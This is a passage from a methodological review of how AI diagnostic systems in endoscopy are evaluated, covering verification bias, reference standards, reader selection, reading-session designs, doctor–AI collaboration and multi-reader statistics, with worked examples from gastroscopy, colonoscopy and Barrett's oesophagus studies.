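Pathologists can only examine lesions that a doctor biopsied or removed. Doctors don't choose these lesions at random, so a study that leaves out the rest has verification bias.

Suppose an AI with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% examines 1,000 lesions, 100 of them neoplastic. It flags 90 neoplastic and 90 benign lesions. The doctors biopsy every flagged lesion, but only one in ten of the rest, chosen at random. They therefore biopsy 91 neoplastic lesions, 90 of which the AI flagged, and 171 benign lesions, 90 of which it flagged. Among the biopsied lesions, the AI's measured sensitivity is 98.9% and its measured specificity is 47.4%.

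Each biopsied unflagged lesion represents ten unflagged lesions, so counting it ten times brings both figures back to 90%. This works only because the doctors chose at random which unflagged lesions to biopsy. If they had chosen the ones that worried them, nobody would know how much weight to give each one.

Requiring a tissue diagnosis for every case excludes only a minority of polyps from a colonoscopy test set, because doctors remove most polyps anyway. The usual exceptions are tiny hyperplastic polyps near the end of the bowel, which doctors may leave in place. These are probably among the easier benign polyps to recognise, so excluding them removes some easy negatives. *Optical diagnosis in still images of colorectal polyps* compared the AI system PolyDeep with four expert endoscopists on 491 polyps, all with a tissue diagnosis. Specificity for neoplasia was 35.5% for the AI and between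 33.8% and 46.8% for the experts. The missing easy cases may partly explain these low values, but the paper's figures can't distinguish this effect from a tendency to diagnose neoplasia when in doubt.

### Dropping the cases on which experts disagree

Keeping only the cases on which experts agree gives a clearer reference standard, but it also raises the scores of both AI systems and endoscopists, because the cases experts disagree on are usually hard.

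*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 500 chest x-rays. Five radiologists voted on each finding, and the majority vote became the reference standard for three other radiologists. Those three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous, but 63% of the time when the vote had been three to two, which is not much better than chance.

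Including the contested cases also obscured real differences between doctors and AI. On x-rays with unanimous votes, the radiologists scored more than 22 points higher than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 at spotting medical devices such as tubes, on a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV. On x-rays with split votes, the AI models scored slightly higher. So dropping contested cases exaggerates accuracy, and including them without saying so can make a weak system look as good as an expert. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting results separately for each level of agreement. A contested case remains uncertain even after a senior doctor breaks the tie because, as Elangovan and colleagues point out, the tie-breaker's answer is one more opinion, and another tie-breaker might choose differently.

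Huang and colleagues provide the most useful example from endoscopy. If doctors discard polyps without sending them to pathology, the optical diagnoses have to be checked another way, and expert auditors are one option. Three experts reviewed images and videos of 487 polyps of 5 mm or less from the Montreal trial of autonomous AI. They knew each polyp's size and location, but not the AI's diagnosis or the pathology result. The primary analysis included only polyps that all three diagnosed the same way with high confidence. An alternative analysis included every polyp, using the diagnosis two experts agreed on or, where they disagreed, the third expert's decision.

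| | All three agreed with high confidence | The remaining polyps | All 487 polyps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenomas identified | 159 of 160 (99.4%) | 77 of 106 (72.6%) | 236 of 266 (88.7%) |
| Non-adenomas identified | 28 of 69 (40.6%) | 113 of 152 (74.3%) | 141 of 221 (63.8%) |

The middle column can be calculated by subtraction because a polyp on which all three agreed gets the same diagnosis under either method. The 99.4% is accurate for the adenomas it covers, but it leaves out 106 of the 266, and the same experts identified fewer than three in four of those. Huang and colleagues recommend the method with two experts and a referee because it covers every polyp. That method is the right choice for an audit, even though it gives a lower figure.

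The specificity is harder to interpret. The three experts confidently agreed that 200 polyps were adenomas, but the pathology diagnosis differed for 41 of them. The experts may have overcalled adenomas, or the laboratory may have missed some. Because a single pathologist set the reference standard, the study can't show how many of the 41 errors were the experts' and how many were the laboratory's. The experts also missed high-grade dysplasia, an advanced precancerous change, in both of the polyps where pathology found it.

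### Keeping the panel and the readers apart

The FDA recommends that clinicians who help set the reference standard should not also be readers. Clinicians who do both will tend to agree with the standard more often than equally accurate readers who don't. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the majority answer becomes the reference standard, each panel member will agree with it 84% of the time, because a member is outvoted only when the other two both disagree. An equally accurate doctor outside the panel will agree with it only about 74% of the time.

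An AI with a true accuracy of 80% would also score about 74%, so it would appear ten points less accurate than the panel members. The bias can instead favour the AI if it was trained on labels that the same panel wrote.

### The 24-hospital trial of AI-assisted gastroscopy

The main result of the largest randomised trial of AI for finding gastric neoplasms depended on the choice of reference standard. *Effect of a Computer-Aided Device for Detecting Gastric Neoplasms* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 29,514 patients at 24 hospitals in China to gastroscopy with or without an AI system called ENDOANGEL. The system tracks which parts of the stomach the doctor has inspected and draws a blue box around each lesion it detects. The box turns red if the system predicts a high risk of neoplasia. Doctors had to biopsy lesions in red boxes and used their own judgement for the rest.

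Each hospital's pathologists made the first diagnosis. Expert pathologists with more than 15 years' experience then reviewed every neoplasm, along with non-neoplastic lesions that had looked suspicious (Zhou, 2026, *AI-Assisted Endoscopy*). They didn't know the first diagnosis or the patient's group. A diagnosis of neoplasia stood if at least one expert agreed with it, while a non-neoplastic diagnosis changed only if at least two experts called the lesion neoplastic.

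Even under that lenient rule, the experts reclassified 804 of 962 low-grade neoplasms (83.58%) as benign. Low-grade neoplasia is the mildest change the trial counted as a neoplasm. The experts also downgraded 7 of 50 high-grade neoplasms, but upgraded only 6 of 837 non-neoplastic lesions.

The patient counts below come from the percentages and the size of each group, 14,767 with AI and 14,747 without. The risk ratio is the detection rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

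| | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pathology | 4.06% (about 600 patients) | 3.57% (about 526) | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.28) | 0.03 |
| After central review | 1.42% (about 210) | 1.25% (about 184) | 1.13 (0.92 to 1.38) | 0.25 |

The relative increase was about 14% both before and after the review, but the number of patients with a neoplasm fell from about 1,126 to 394. The uncertainty of a risk ratio for a rare outcome depends mostly on the number of events and is roughly inversely proportional to its square root. Losing nearly two-thirds of the events should therefore make the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. A simple calculation from the counts in the table gives intervals of 1.02 to 1.28 before the review and 0.94 to 1.39 after it, close to the published ones.

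The reviewed result is compatible with anything from 8% fewer neoplasms to 38% more, so the trial failed to establish a benefit. Dong, Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI did not improve detection, and the headline of the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds* is stronger still. Detecting a true difference between 1.25% and 1.42% with 80% power would take roughly 70,000 patients per group, almost five times as many as this trial had.

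The significant result from local pathology isn't good evidence for the AI, because the experts overturned most of those diagnoses on review. The overturned diagnoses were also about 14% more common with AI. After the review, the AI's advantage fell from about one extra patient with a neoplasm per 200 examinations to one per 590.

In the trial's protocol, *The effectiveness of a computer-aided system in improving the detection rate*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2023) assumed that AI would raise detection from 2.5% to 4.0%, a much larger effect than the trial found. They chose a sample of 30,000 mainly to test a second primary outcome, the share of gastric cancers found early. That share was 41.46% with AI and 39.05% without, and the data were compatible with a risk ratio anywhere from 0.62 to 1.81.

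The reporting of the main outcome also changed. The protocol called for expert review only when a lesion's pathology didn't match its appearance. A conference abstract, Dong, Lianlian and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of an intelligent endoscopic assistant device for detecting gastric neoplasms*, gave the significant unreviewed result first and described the review as pre-specified. The 2026 paper names the reviewed rate as the primary outcome. The reviewed rate is more trustworthy, but a protocol should specify in advance which diagnosis counts.

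AI clearly made the examinations more complete, though they took slightly longer. The average number of blind spots, meaning standard parts of the stomach that the doctor didn't inspect, fell from 2.52 to 1.07. AI may improve detection more for less experienced doctors. Endoscopists with under three years' experience found neoplasms in 1.44% of patients with AI and 0.78% without (risk ratio 1.83, interval 1.04 to 3.21), but this analysis was exploratory and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect.

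The evidence about tired doctors is weaker. The risk ratio was 1.60 during periods of fatigue and 1.03 at other times, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). These figures also come from the per-protocol analysis, which leaves out patients whose examinations broke the trial's rules. The protocol excludes AI-assisted examinations that missed more than two parts of the stomach, but it excludes equally incomplete examinations without AI only if something such as retained food blocked the view. This could favour the AI. The full analysis may be biased against the AI, because some endoscopists in the control group switched it on.

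Within the AI group, the system identified 100% of confirmed adenocarcinomas (the usual form of gastric cancer), 91.9% of high-grade neoplasms and 57.1% of low-grade ones. Verification bias affects all three figures. Doctors had to biopsy any area the AI marked with a red box, while a neoplasm that neither the AI nor the doctor flagged would probably never have reached a pathologist.

Zhou notes that most earlier studies of AI in gastroscopy did not require a central pathology review. If the local pathologists in those studies diagnosed low-grade neoplasia as freely as those in this trial, many of the extra neoplasms the studies credited to AI were benign.

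## Choosing the experts and running the reading sessions

When a paper reports that an AI system performs as well as experts, the result depends partly on which doctors took part and the conditions they worked under. Both vary a great deal between studies.

### Who counts as an expert

Some investigators define expertise by years of practice. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), who tested a system for cancer at the junction of the oesophagus and stomach in *Development and Validation of an AI Foundation Model for Endoscopic Diagnosis*, counted anyone with more than ten years of endoscopy experience as an expert. Others count procedures. Two polyp-detection trials from 2024, listed in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, required more than 5,000 colonoscopies. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in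 medical decision-making*, required five years of colonoscopy experience and some practice in optical diagnosis with digitally enhanced images.

A third approach is to choose experts by their experience with the disease itself. Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists*, studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that can lead to cancer. Following a European guideline, they required experts to work regularly with Barrett's patients and to have performed at least 30 removals of neoplastic lesions and 30 ablations, which destroy the abnormal lining.

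Studies define expertise differently, so a doctor with six years' practice and 1,500 colonoscopies could count as an expert under Reverberi and colleagues' definition, a non-expert in a 2022 trial that set the threshold at 2,000 procedures, and neither expert nor novice in a trial that required experts to have done 5,000. None of these definitions sets a minimum number of procedures per year, so a doctor who rarely sees an early cancer can qualify as an expert on seniority alone.

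*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the participants in the Barrett's trial. The experts who replied averaged 15 years of practice and 71 Barrett's cases a year, and the non-experts averaged 10 years and 60 cases. The two groups differed more in how many patients they had treated over their careers, with 33 for experts and 19 for non-experts. A rule based on years of practice would probably have classified many of these non-experts as experts.

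An expert is usually best defined by the experience closest to the task, such as the number of early Barrett's cancers a doctor has diagnosed or treated. Whatever definition investigators choose, they should publish each reader's experience so that others can apply a different one.

### How the panel changes the result

Ma and colleagues compared their AI with doctors on 914 images. The AI was right on 92.6% of them, trainees with less than three years' experience on 70.4%, doctors with three to ten years on 73.5%, and those with more than ten years on 81.5%. The AI therefore outscored the trainees by about 22 percentage points and the most experienced group by about 11.

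The choice of panel can also change the kind of advantage an AI appears to have. The table shows unaided results from the Barrett's trial, which cover all 96 videos for the AI and the experts but, for the non-experts, only the half that they watched first without AI.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.2% | 68.9% | 81.3% |
| Six Barrett's experts | 83.3% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
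| Six non-experts at Barrett's referral centres | 78.7% | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Four non-experts at secondary care hospitals | 68.0% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Six non-experts in private practice | 62.0% | 74.2% | 67.7% |

The AI found more neoplasia than the experts and raised fewer false alarms. It found far more neoplasia than the doctors in private practice but also raised more false alarms than they did. The experts were hardly more accurate overall than the non-experts at referral centres, and found more neoplasia mainly because they suspected it more readily.

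The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, for example all from one clinic, may not represent the device's future users. A small panel's results also depend heavily on which readers happen to be chosen. Jukema, Kusters and colleagues (2024) recruited 44 general endoscopists from six countries for *Computer-aided diagnosis improves characterization of Barrett's neoplasia by general endoscopists*, a study by the BONS-AI consortium, which develops AI for Barrett's oesophagus. Their median sensitivity without AI was 84%, but a quarter of them scored below about 72% and a quarter above about 90%, so a panel of three or four could easily have scored near either figure.

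Doctors who volunteer may differ from those who decline. Meinikheim and colleagues invited 12 experts and 21 non-experts, and six experts and 16 non-experts completed the trial. The researchers acknowledge that those who took part may have viewed AI more favourably.

### What readers should know and control

At work, an endoscopist knows why the patient came and what earlier examinations found. Reader studies often withhold this information, as Jukema and colleagues did. This is fair when the aim is to compare how well people and software interpret the same images. If the results are meant to support a claim about diagnosis in practice, the doctors should get the information they normally have, because without it they lose an advantage they would have over the AI.

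Doctors reading recordings also can't wash the area, move closer or change the lighting when they are unsure, as they could during an examination. Replaying the video partly makes up for this. In the Barrett's trial, readers could replay a video as often as they liked but couldn't return to it after moving on. The readers in Reverberi and colleagues' study also worked at their own pace. Without a time limit, readers may study a lesion for longer than they would with a patient waiting, but a strict limit is worse for a comparison with AI because it handicaps only the doctors. Unless time pressure is part of the question, investigators can set no time limit and record how long readers take.

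Readers who will use the AI need training on it. The FDA recommends explaining what the device does and giving readers normal and abnormal practice cases that don't appear in the test. Readers should also practise using any unfamiliar rating scale. An AI's display can be confusing. The Barrett's system drew a coloured overlay that appeared and disappeared as the camera moved, and some participants told Roser and colleagues that its traffic lights and bars were partly incomprehensible. If doctors are still learning the display during the test, the AI will seem less helpful than it might be after a week of use.

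Investigators can make the task more realistic by asking readers for a decision as well as a rating. The FDA wants sensitivity and specificity to be based on an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and suggests collecting a finer rating straight afterwards. In the Barrett's trial, a reader who suspected neoplasia had to mark the spot to biopsy, and a mark in the wrong place counted as a miss.

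Jukema and colleagues also asked about biopsies, but one of the three possible answers was "uncertain", with a biopsy to follow, and they left those answers out of the accuracy figures. As they point out, doctors could therefore avoid a hard case without lowering their score. Without AI, the median endoscopist was uncertain about 22% of the videos and had a specificity of 90% on the rest. With AI, these figures were 13% and 98%. In practice an uncertain doctor takes a biopsy, so the answer is effectively positive. If the uncertain answers were spread evenly over healthy and diseased cases, counting them as positive would reduce specificity to roughly 70% without AI and 85% with it, although the AI's benefit would be larger.

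### The laboratory effect

Even with a realistic task, readers know that no patient depends on their answers. The difference between how doctors read in a study and how they read at work is called the laboratory effect. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) measured it in mammography. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that they hadn't, so the study could compare how the same doctors read the same images in both settings.

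On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), and their results varied less from one radiologist to another (P < 0.01). If endoscopists behave the same way, a reader study will underestimate their performance without affecting the AI's score, and will exaggerate the differences between individual doctors.

It isn't settled whether reading in a laboratory raises or lowers doctors' scores. Radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than at work, but the laboratory set was also heavily enriched with cancers. Investigators therefore can't correct for the laboratory effect by adding a fixed number of points to the doctors' scores. If the hospital has kept the recordings, they can measure the effect by including some cases that the readers diagnosed at work, as Gur and colleagues did.

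### Arranging the sessions

In a fully crossed study, every doctor reads every case, both with and without AI. Each doctor and each case serves as its own control, so an unusually good reader or an unusually hard case can't favour one side. According to the FDA, this design has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases, but it requires a lot of reading. In the study by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 doctors each judged 504 clips twice, making 21,168 diagnoses in total.

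A split design reduces the work by giving each group of doctors its own block of cases. With 20 doctors and 400 cases, a fully crossed study needs 8,000 readings for each condition. Splitting the doctors into four groups of five, with 100 cases per group, cuts this to 2,000, but the study loses power and the blocks may differ in difficulty. Investigators can also split the doctors so that some read with AI and others without. No doctor then reads a case twice, but any difference in skill between the groups can be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

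If the same doctors read with and without AI, the order matters. In sequential reading, the doctor gives a diagnosis, sees the AI's output, and may then change the answer. This suits a device meant as a second reader, and because the two answers come minutes apart, the doctor's good and bad days affect them equally. But the second answer also benefits from extra time, and readers may put less effort into the first if they know help is coming. To discourage this, the FDA suggests withholding the AI on some randomly chosen cases and telling readers so only after they have committed to an answer.

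In a crossover design, readers see half the cases with AI and half without in the first session, then swap the halves in the second. Suppose AI adds 5 points of accuracy and practice adds 3 points between sessions. If readers see every case without AI first, the measured gain from AI is 8 points. In a crossover, the measured gain is 8 points for cases read first without AI but only 2 for those read first with AI, because practice then improves the unaided reading. The average is 5 points, the true gain. Crossover designs suit AI that runs throughout an examination, such as polyp detectors.

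Swapping the order of the sessions cancels the effect of practice but not of memory, because a reader who recalls the AI's answer from the first session isn't really unaided in the second. The FDA therefore advises a washout period of at least four weeks between readings of the same case, and asks for supporting data if investigators choose a different gap. A longer gap may be better for memorable lesions, but it lengthens the study, and more readers may drop out.

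| Design | Bias it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Differences between doctors and between cases | The most reading, and a risk that readers remember cases |
| Different doctors with and without AI | Memory and practice | More readers, and groups that may differ in skill |
| Sequential | Day-to-day variation in the same doctor | The second answer gains from extra time, and readers may neglect the first |
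| Crossover with washout | Practice and, if the gap is long enough, memory | Weeks of delay, and more day-to-day variation |

Each reader should also see the cases in a different random order. Otherwise the same lesions come last for everyone, when attention is lowest. The FDA recommends randomising readers, cases and reading conditions, for example with a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in each position.

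### The Barrett's and colonoscopy studies

The first two studies to examine aided reading in endoscopy closely show how much these choices matter. Their software is several years old, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

Reverberi and colleagues showed 504 short colonoscopy clips, each with one lesion, to 10 experts and 11 non-experts from five countries. In the first session, a commercial system only drew a box around the lesion (CADe). In the second, it also gave a diagnosis (CADx), which let the study separate the effect of CADx from that of CADe. Each doctor saw the clips in a different random order and received no feedback. At least two weeks passed between the two readings of each batch.

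With the AI's diagnosis, doctors' odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.39 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.51). A doctor who was right 75% of the time unaided would be right about 81% of the time with the AI. The odds were multiplied by 3.48 when the AI was right and by 0.54 when it was wrong. A doctor who was right half the time unaided would be right about 78% of the time when the AI was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong.

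The main weakness is that all the doctors read without AI first, as in the study by Mizutani and colleagues, so any improvement from practice would be credited to the AI. The gap between sessions was also half of what the FDA advises. In the second session, the doctors had to report the AI's diagnosis and how confident it seemed, which may have made them pay more attention to the AI than they would at work.

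Meinikheim and colleagues dealt with the problem of order by randomising it. They recorded 96 videos of 15 to 90 seconds from 72 consecutive patients at one German hospital, and 51 of the videos showed neoplasia. The 22 endoscopists, from 12 centres, judged every video twice, once with the AI and once without. The videos were randomly split into group A, where the AI came second, and group B, where it came first. The table shows the results for the 16 non-experts.

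| | First viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Group A videos | Without AI: sensitivity 69.8%, specificity 67.3% | With AI: sensitivity 78.0%, specificity 72.7% |
| Group B videos | With AI: sensitivity 73.1%, specificity 61.1% | Without AI: sensitivity 73.1%, specificity 60.3% |

The paper concludes from group A that non-experts benefited from AI. But there was no washout period, and group A's gain includes any improvement from a second viewing. No group watched twice without AI, so the study couldn't measure that improvement separately. Group B can't be used to estimate it either, because its readers had already seen the AI's answers when they gave their "unaided" ones.

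Memory can't affect the first viewings, and in these accuracy was no better with AI (67.5%) than without it (68.6%). However, the two figures come from different videos. Counts in the follow-up by Roser and colleagues imply that the AI was right on 40 of the 47 videos in group A, and therefore on only 38 of the 49 in group B. Every doctor had the same split, so this imbalance didn't average out. A separate random split for each doctor would have solved the problem without any drawback.

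The AI's sensitivity of 92.2% counts 47 of 51 neoplastic videos as correct, but in eight of those 47 its marking of the lesion wasn't steady. Counting only markings that stayed on the screen for three seconds gives a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 82.2%. The experts had a sensitivity of 83.3%, so whether the AI was more sensitive than the experts depends on how long a marking has to last. The paper's abstract reports that the experts scored significantly below the AI, but its conclusion describes the two as comparable.

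### Later studies of aided reading

Jukema and colleagues obtained much stronger results in the same disease. With AI, the general endoscopists' median sensitivity rose from 84% to 96% and their specificity from 90% to 98%, about the level of ten Barrett's experts without AI (95% and 96%). The task was easier than in the German trial because each clip showed 5 to 10 seconds of magnified views of an already selected area, and the set excluded low-grade dysplasia, on which pathologists often disagree.

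All 44 doctors read without AI first, so practice may explain part of the gain. There was no washout period according to the methods section, but a strict one according to the discussion. Readers can't tell which is right, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust the comparison.

Ma and colleagues used a different design, in which the aided and unaided doctors were different people. They divided the ten doctors at each level into two groups of five, one with AI and one without, and don't say that they did so at random. The abstract obscures this design by saying that accuracy "improves" with the model's help, from 70.4% to 85.0% for trainees, from 73.5% to 85.2% for the middle group, and from 81.5% to 87.0% for experts. These are differences between separate groups, and the team didn't measure any individual doctor's improvement.

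With only five doctors in each group, the results depend partly on which doctors were in it. The published confidence intervals, about 2.5 points either way for the experts, don't account for this; they are what 914 independent images would give. If accuracy varies between doctors of similar experience with a standard deviation of 6 points, two groups of five would differ by 5.5 points or more about one time in seven, even without AI. The experts' gain of 5.5 points could therefore easily be due to chance, but the trainees' gain of 14.6 points almost certainly isn't, unless the groups differed from the start.

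### Why doctors with AI often do worse than the AI alone

Doctors aided by AI do worse than the AI alone often enough that the pattern needs explaining. In Ma and colleagues' study, all three aided groups were less accurate than the AI, which scored 92.6%. In the German Barrett's trial, experts with AI reached 72.7%, against 81.3% for the AI alone. However, Reverberi and colleagues found that doctors and AI together did better than either alone, and Jukema and colleagues' endoscopists did slightly better than their AI.

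Roser and colleagues followed each decision in group A of the Barrett's trial, where doctors answered first without AI and then with it. Across the 1,034 decisions in their tables, the doctors were right 68.7% of the time before seeing the AI's output and 74.5% afterwards. They would have reached 85.1% if they had copied the AI every time, and 91.9% if they had always known whether to trust the AI's answer or their own.

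The losses came from cases in which either the doctor or the AI was right, but not both.

| | Decisions | Doctor switched to the correct or incorrect answer the AI supported |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first | 240 | 86 (36%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first | 70 | 20 (29%) |

When the doctors disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time, and whether the AI was right made little difference. The six experts switched to the AI's answer in 28% of cases both when it was right (16 of 57) and when it was wrong (5 of 18). Some of these disagreements may have been about where to take the biopsy rather than whether the patient had neoplasia.

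Doctors gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one (over-reliance) in 20 cases. They disregarded correct advice in 165 cases, or 16% of all decisions, staying wrong in 154 and abandoning a correct answer that the AI supported in 11. The abstract reports that doctors changed 9% of initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, but the paper's own counts give 31 of 710, or 4.4%. The order of reading probably contributed to the disregard of correct advice, since a doctor who has already recorded an answer may be reluctant to change it. Over-reliance could be more common in live use, where the AI's marking is visible from the start.

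Roser and colleagues attribute the ignored advice to algorithm aversion. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a European training curriculum by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025), uses that term for distrust that begins after a user sees the system make a mistake. Its term for holding on to an existing belief, conservatism bias, seems to fit better here. The participants who answered the survey rated the AI as fairly trustworthy, and in interviews doctors often couldn't say why they had ignored it, beyond that it "did not feel right".

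Both groups recommend AI that explains its reasoning, but Mori and colleagues concede that there is no established way to remove these biases and that no study has tested whether training would help. A more modest idea is to display the AI's confidence. In the Barrett's trial, steady markings accounted for 82% of the changes to a correct answer but only 38% of the changes to an incorrect one, so the steadiness of the markings was already a useful hint.

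### Combining independent judgements

If doctors can't tell good AI advice from bad, another option is to have them judge cases without seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

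They applied the tie-break procedure to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy readings, and compared it with showing people the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

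Berger and colleagues distinguish between two faults in how people use advice, accepting too little of it and being poor at telling right advice from wrong. A measure called d′ captures the second fault by taking the difference between the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice, after converting each rate to a position on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1, and someone who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The averages in this analysis correspond to about 0.4, and the rates in the Barrett's trial to about 0.2. Explanations from the AI didn't consistently raise d′ in the data sets that included them, which is a reason to doubt the remedy proposed by Roser and colleagues and by Mori and colleagues.

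If all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tie-break procedure is

H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H,

where H is the accuracy of each person and A that of the AI. The first term covers cases in which both are right at once, and the other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With doctors at 70% and an AI at 85%, the result is 84.7%. Doctors who received the same AI's advice, and accepted it at the average rates above, would reach about 77%. But the AI alone would score 85%, so when the software is much more accurate than the doctors, the tie-break mostly recovers what they would otherwise lose by ignoring it.

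The procedure also needs a second doctor in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set, which is difficult during a live endoscopy. Berger and colleagues suggest keeping senior doctors for this role, since a weak tie-breaker can make the result worse than simple advice would. Nobody has shown that this is the best arrangement for colonoscopy, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, finds no consensus on how doctors and AI should work together. Investigators can calculate how the tie-break procedure would have performed using data from any study in which several doctors read the same cases without AI.

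## Comparing one AI system with a group of readers

A reader study produces a table with a row for each case, a column for each doctor and a column for the AI. If 14 doctors each read 150 cancers, the table holds 2,100 human answers on cancer cases. Treating these answers as independent observations gives the doctors' average sensitivity a margin of error of about two percentage points, but a realistic margin is about three times as wide.

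### Why the answers can't be pooled

Answers in one column all come from the same doctor, who may be sharper or more suspicious than most. Answers in one row all concern the same lesion, which may be obvious to everyone or to nobody. When R readers each read C cases, the variance of their mean accuracy is

reader variance / R + case variance / C + interaction variance / (R × C).

Reader variance describes how much doctors differ from each other, and case variance describes how much cases differ in difficulty. The interaction term covers the remaining variance, such as when one doctor finds a lesion hard and another finds it easy. Only the interaction term shrinks in proportion to the total number of answers. If readers differ by a standard deviation of 8 points, that alone adds a standard error of 4.6 points with 3 readers (8/√3) and 2.1 points with 14 (8/√14), however many cases they read.

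The table below assumes that doctors find 70% of cancers on average and differ by those 8 points. It also assumes that the share of doctors who find a given cancer has a standard deviation of 28 points across cancers.

| Readers and cancers | Standard error if all answers were independent | Standard error allowing for readers and cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 readers, 150 cancers | 2.2 points | 5.4 points |
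| 14 readers, 150 cancers | 1.0 point | 3.2 points |
| 14 readers, 1,500 cancers | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

Ten times as many cancers would make the pooled analysis look extremely precise, but the real uncertainty would fall by less than a third.

### Methods and what they generalise to

Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis is the usual name for statistics that allow for chance variation in both readers and cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes a widely used version named after Obuchowski and Rockette. The analyst calculates a score for each doctor under each condition, such as the area under the ROC curve with and without AI. The model then separates the effect of the condition from differences between doctors and from differences in how much each doctor's score changes between conditions. The remaining errors are correlated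 because all the doctors read the same cases. The analyst can estimate that correlation by leaving out one case at a time and measuring how the scores change together.

This method suits a comparison of aided and unaided reading. When an AI working alone is compared with a panel of doctors, only the doctors contribute reader variance, but the AI's score still depends on which cases are in the test. A bootstrap can account for variation in both doctors and cases. The analyst draws doctors and cases at random with replacement, recalculates the gap between the AI and the panel, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. Three or four doctors are too few to resample well, so the resulting confidence interval tends to be too narrow.

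A mixed model analyses individual answers instead of scores. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from the condition (with or without AI) plus a random effect for each reader and each case. Without the case effect, the model doesn't account for some lesions being hard for everyone, so a paper has to state which random effects it used. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), a study from outside the gut, included random effects for reader and patient in its main model. Thirty-two clinicians each assessed 25 patients drawn at random from 195. A further check also let the change between the two rounds vary by reader, which matters because some doctors may gain far more from AI than others.

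McNemar's test is a simpler method that compares two sets of answers to the same cases, using only the cases where exactly one of the two answers is right. It can compare an AI with one doctor, or with a panel's combined verdict, but it treats that doctor or panel as fixed.

| Analysis | What the result applies to |
|---|---|
| MRMC analysis with readers and cases both random | Similar doctors reading similar cases |
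| MRMC analysis with readers fixed | These doctors reading similar cases |
| Mixed model with random effects for reader and case | Similar doctors reading similar cases |
| McNemar's test | This doctor or panel reading similar cases |
| Rank-sum test on one score per doctor | Similar doctors reading these cases |

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about doctors in general. If a study has fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the claim to those readers.

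The rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) test ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to score higher. It is a reasonable way to compare experts with trainees. Yao, Nishida and colleagues (2025) used it in *Usefulness of artificial intelligence in diagnosing early gastric cancer using magnifying endoscopy* to compare five AI scores with those of ten endoscopists on 195 magnified stomach images. They reported that the AI was significantly more sensitive (P = 0.002).

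The five AI scores came from five versions of one network. The team split its training images into five parts and trained each version on a different set of four, so any two versions shared three-quarters of their training images. All five versions classified the same 195 test images. A hospital would install one system, so the five versions aren't a sample of systems that doctors would use.

Counting the AI five times also makes the difference statistically significant without adding any doctors or patients. When a single AI outranks all ten doctors, the smallest possible two-sided P value is 2/11, or 0.18. With five AI scores it is 2/3,003, or about 0.0007, and training more versions would lower it further. The published value is higher because of ties and the approximation used.

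The AI did outperform the doctors on these images. Every version had a sensitivity of at least 98.9% and a specificity of at least 97%, and no doctor came close to matching both. The choice of images is a stronger reason to doubt the result. They came from the hospital that supplied the training images, and most of the non-cancerous ones were included without a biopsy because endoscopists had confidently judged them harmless. This selection probably excluded the benign lesions most easily mistaken for cancer.

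### Individual readers and the average expert

Yao and colleagues published every doctor's results, which show how misleading an average can be. These are the five non-experts.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert 1 | 95.8% | 49.0% |
| Non-expert 2 | 44.2% | 96.0% |
| Non-expert 3 | 41.1% | 93.0% |
| Non-expert 4 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Non-expert 5 | 88.4% | 68.0% |
| Average | 69.7% | 76.8% |

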